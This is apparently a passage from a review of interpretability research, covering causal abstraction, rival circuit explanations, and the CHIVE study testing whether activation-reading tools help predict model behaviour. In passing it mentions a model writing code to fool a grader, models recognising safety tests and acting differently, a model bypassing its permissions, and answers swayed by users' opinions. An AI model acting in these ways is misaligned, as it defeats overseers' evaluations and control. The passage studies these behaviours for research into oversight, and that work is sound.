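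To keep patched states close to natural ones, Grant and colleagues adapted a training penalty for distributed alignment search. If a swap should produce a state that represents "income high, debt low", the penalty grows as the patched state moves away from the average of natural states with those values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In an artificial task, training with only a version of the penalty cut the difference between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the method then worked better on classes it had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues warn that states closer to the natural range can still activate hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones.

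### Matching any algorithm to any network

The results of causal abstraction depend on how freely researchers can match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. They might match a variable to particular neurons, to a direction in the activations, or to a complicated nonlinear function of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that:

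- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly speaking, if every input produces a distinct pattern in a layer, a complicated enough function can identify the input from the pattern and replace the pattern with one that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The function then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

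Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with the Mary and John task. They used language models with random weights, which could not do the task. With a nonlinear function, the swaps still had the predicted effect 100% of the time. When they allowed only linear functions, the swaps' accuracy rose during training, roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

The nonlinear function that produced the perfect matches failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, so it would not help someone who wanted to know what the model would do with a new name. Sutter and colleagues recommend restricting the function to a linear one if there is reason to think the model encodes the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a function to allow. Distributed alignment search normally uses a linear function, so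 the theorem does not undermine its results, but those results depend on the assumption that the model stores the relevant information linearly.

### When rival explanations give the same answer

Having several explanations may not matter if they give the same answer about the change someone is asking about. The analysts' two loan circuits give different answers only at incomes above £40,000, so an applicant who asks about an income of £35,000 can use either one.

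This reply is especially convincing for explanations that have passed swap tests. If two algorithms both correctly predict the result of a swap, they agree on it, because the network gave only one result. They can then disagree only about swaps nobody has tried, or about how to describe the network. Some differences in description are real even when the outputs match. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 models that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. All were at least 96% accurate, but comparing sets of models by their internal activations separated those that sorted the list from those that counted duplicates.

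Few of these studies test whether different explanations of one model agree about particular cases. The variance study mainly measures overlap and average error, which don't show whether two circuits give the same answer to the same prompt. The 85 XOR circuits agree on the inputs tested, but only because Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that did.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the reply more directly. In their task, a model sees a sequence of words, then sees the start of it again and must supply the next word. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, pairs of circuits overlapped by less than 0.4 on average, but circuits extracted with words from one frequency range were nearly as accurate on words from the others. In all but the smallest model, swapping in the internal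 state from a prompt with words of another frequency made the output follow that prompt at least 94% of the time. They also built small models known to use two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

Their comparison of individual examples is less convincing, because the agreement is about what the circuits' accuracy alone would produce. In all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. The circuits were right about 88–96% of the time, depending on the model. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 79% of examples, and at 96% they would agree on 92%.

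Mahale found the same pattern after correcting for chance. Pairs of circuits scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, made mostly unrelated mistakes. Rival circuits may therefore agree in most cases because they are usually right, but disagree about which changes would make the model fail.

Circuits also tend not to reproduce the mistakes of the model they are supposed to explain. Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested several circuits for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The circuits matched the model's answer on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. A circuit that doesn't make a particular mistake can't reliably show what would have corrected it.

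Competing explanations may be most common for close decisions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative subsets that were enough to produce the same answer were common when the model's confidence was low and rarer when it was high. A small change is more likely to reverse a low-confidence answer, so the decisions for which people most want to know what would have changed the outcome may also have the most competing explanations.

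## Whether reading a model's internals helps predict what would change its behaviour

People can compare explanations of a model by how well each helps them predict the model's behaviour after a change. For example, someone who knows only that the loan network's score is income minus debt will wrongly predict approval at an income of 5 and a debt of 2. Someone who also knows about the penalty for incomes above 4 will correctly predict refusal.

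Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict how changes would affect a model's behaviour. The idea goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which proposed asking people what they would change in an input to get a particular output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal instead changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output. As far as they knew, nobody had measured this before for machine learning.

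People often guess correctly without any explanation, so Hase and Bansal tested each person both without and with one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

Here P is the predictor, x is the original input, y is the model's output for it, x′ is the changed input and e is the explanation. The explanation is useful if P is right more often with it than without it. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual tests, students were right 63% of the time without explanations. Only one of five explanation methods clearly helped. It showed students the known example that the model treated as most similar to the input, and it raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

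In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether the explanations language models write help readers predict the models' answers to related questions. If a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say penguins can fly too. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then said it is not hard to find pork belly there. On yes-or-no questions, readers' predictions matched the models' answers about 80% of the time, and more convincing explanations did not lead to better predictions.

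Chen and colleagues also point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation, but people can hardly use them to predict anything. This test measures what a reader can work out, so a trace plus weights would do badly on it.

### Finding unexpected behaviour and its causes

Tests of this kind have mostly used narrow cases, such as hints that researchers plant in a prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find more varied ones. It works as follows:

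1. Run a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.
3. Have the second model run 5–15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and a third model uses the yes-or-no question to count how many show the behaviour.
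4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and discard the poorly supported ones.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 to less than 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually followed these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. The table below shows how often it made this mistake after various edits.

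| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% |

The names "max" and "min" are clearly misleading because they suggest the limits of the range. Either name alone causes few mistakes, so editing either one prevents most of the mistakes.

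This case shows why Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as ground truth. The investigating model listed one hypothesis, that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to seem helpful, as refuted. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so the experiment did not completely rule out that hypothesis.

### Testing tools that read activations

To test interpretability tools, Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims such as "renaming the parameters to a and b would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Leaving out the results in between made it less likely that chance would decide the label. The false claims were also plausible, since the investigating model had chosen to try each edit.

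They then filtered out claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not recur when they repeated the experiment. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

For each claim, a predictor agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

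- An activation oracle is a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its training questions have known answers, such as which words come before or after the activation.
- A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, a second copy of the model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.
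- From a sparse autoencoder, the agent received the 15 most active features at each position it chose, with a short label for each.

The table shows the results for Gemma with predictor agents from three companies. Each score is the chance that an agent gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
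|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's score a lot. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of requests and the number of positions the agent could inspect, the difference from Opus's transcript-only score stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Rewriting the agents' instructions by hand did not help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better ones. The result was the same on all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma.

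These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one predictor or a poor choice of settings. They do not show how much better the predictions could have been, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools affected the agents' answers. With each tool, Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on roughly a tenth of the claims, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% when the edit had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% when the edit changed the behaviour.

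For the function with misleading names, the autoencoder's description included the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent predict that renaming the parameters would matter. In another case, a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma requested the goals of a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent lowered its estimate that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, and wrongly concluded that it would not.

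The main problem Karvonen and colleagues identify is that the tools' outputs describe both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never state that one caused the other. Of 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal connection for only three (0.6%). Checking every position in the transcript raised this to just 1.2%, so the agents' choice of where to look explains little of the shortfall.

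Weaker clues were more common. Descriptions gave some support to the proposed cause in 47% of cases where the edit mattered and in 30% of cases where it did not. But adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions raised the score by only 0.001. The agents could already get most of the same information from the transcript.

This helps explain why the tools can seem informative in other tests. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, asked a model to answer questions using only an autoencoder's descriptions. With four publicly released autoencoders, the model picked the true continuation of a text from ten options 97–99% of the time. Yet 76–93% of the statements in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the original text. The test shows that the descriptions contain information about the text,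 but not that they add anything for someone who can read the text itself.

Training also does little to make natural language autoencoders describe causes correctly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a description in which an activation responds to words like "sorry" and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

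The same kinds of tools had done better in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and see whether an investigator can find it. In one game, the model keeps a word secret, and the investigator can look for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the prompt. CHIVE's behaviours rarely leave such an obvious clue because their causes are ordinary parts of the prompt, such as a parameter's name.

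Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need the weights or a circuit. The loan network and its twin show that this can happen, since their activations for the refused applicant are identical. Although this means activations can't guarantee an answer, they could still improve predictions on average. Karvonen and colleagues also say the information may be there, but that finding it would take better tools or better use of them.

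### What the test leaves out

All three tools read activations without changing them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and other interventions because an agent that could intervene might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against interventions. They also did not test attribution graphs, which researchers have checked in other ways.

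The same tool can be more useful when researchers use it to intervene on the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an experiment in which an autoencoder's description suggested that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. This intervention tested a counterfactual about the model's internal state, which reading the description alone could not do.

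Some researchers use interpretability tools to suggest hypotheses, then test them by other means. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this adds much when someone already knows which behaviour to explain. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every case and model. But four cases is a small sample, and Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions.

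In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give reasons not to dismiss the tools. Most of CHIVE's behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. Anthropic's safety reports use the tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader, and such behaviour might have clearer internal representations. The researchers still consider failure on simple, checkable cases a discouraging sign for the harder ones.

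One of the paper's authors makes a similar point in a comment on a forum version of the post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. The author calls the test fair but argues that reading internals is most promising where experiments on prompts are difficult. For example, a model might avoid harming someone only because it has recognised a safety test. To check this with prompts, researchers would have to build a realistic scenario in which the model could kill a person, which is hard to do.

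### Claims about what a model believed

In safety reports, researchers often use these tools to find out what a model believed, without asking what would have changed its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The researchers take activations from three depths in the model and compare the oracle's scores for the two words. They also swap the order of the words in the question, in case the oracle tends to give the later one a higher score.

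Knowing that a model has recognised a test can be useful, but people usually also want to know whether recognising it affected the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues' blog post cites a safety report which concluded that a model had viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them if it had viewed doing so as illegitimate. Correctly detecting the model's belief does not show that this counterfactual is true.

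The loan network has the same problem. A tool could correctly report the same surplus for the applicants at (3, 2) and (5, 4), but raising h1 to 2 reverses only the refusal at (3, 2).

It is also hard to establish that an activation represents a belief. The developers of natural language autoencoders made test prompts more realistic and found that the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned testing less often. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that an activation representing only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence" and testing them with interventions where possible. They also recommend reporting which conclusions a reader could have drawn from the transcript alone.

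### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model saw one of its own responses and had to predict, yes or no, whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

The training helped with a different kind of question. In one test, users asked whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly and gave their own opinion. The model had to predict whether its answer would change if the user removed the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change every time. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where its answer would change and in 9% of cases where it would not. It did less well on exam questions with planted hints, where it predicted a change in 83% of cases where its answer would change and in 53% where it would not. The larger model also improved but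 still predicted a change too rarely.

Both models also improved on new claims from CHIVE, including some based on simulated conversations unlike those in the training data. Their scores came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's, which read the same transcripts but had not received this training.

However, the models may not have learned to inspect their own internals. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Likewise, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did when trained on data about Llama. If a model had used information that only it could access, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

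Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker results. The explanations helped less capable models predict the effects of edits, but they misled more capable ones by confidently suggesting changes that often would not work.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had found similar problems in models without special training. They asked seven models to edit an input so that their own answer would change to a specified one, then gave each model its edited input. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to edit the problem so that it would answer 25, the model increased the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, but the model answered 26.

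On school mathematics problems, the models' changes produced the intended answer at most 13% of the time. On film reviews, where the models only had to reverse a positive or negative judgement, the success rates ranged from 42% to 99%. Leaving the earlier conversation visible raised the rates on mathematics to 17–86%, perhaps because the conversation contained the target number. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. The task is also harder than CHIVE's, since a model has to find a change that works instead of judging one it is given.

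### When the written reasoning omits the cause

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not reveal what affected the answer. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool that showed the importance of list position could have helped here, but the three tools did not improve predictions about this model overall. The agent that saw only the transcript scored 0.87, and the tools did not help even on the claims where that agent was unsure.

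*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* shows that interventions can reveal an influence that a model's responses often don't mention. The researchers asked two reasoning models to judge whether the writer of a post was in the wrong, with and without a suggestion from the user that the writer was. The suggestion lowered the first model's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and the second's from 72.3% to 62.5%. But a keyword search and manual check found that only 4 of 500 responses from the first model and 113 of 500 from the second explicitly mentioned the suggestion.

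To find where the suggestion took effect, the researchers compared the models' next-token probabilities for the same written response with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They then trained a small network to edit the activations so that the probabilities under one prompt matched those under the other. The most important edits were often at spaces, punctuation and the words of the question. The patching experiment described earlier targeted these places. It recovered only a small part of the suggestion's effect, but about 2 to 8 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

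Training the small network to match activations instead worked worse. In one model, the network recovered 20.4% of the effect on the output when trained this way, compared with 47.8% when trained on the output itself. Accurately reconstructing an activation therefore doesn't reliably capture what matters for behaviour, which is also a concern for natural language autoencoders.

These results do not contradict the CHIVE study. The researchers behind them already had the models' outputs under both prompts and used interventions to find where the difference arose. CHIVE's agents had to predict the difference from a single transcript and activations recorded without intervention.
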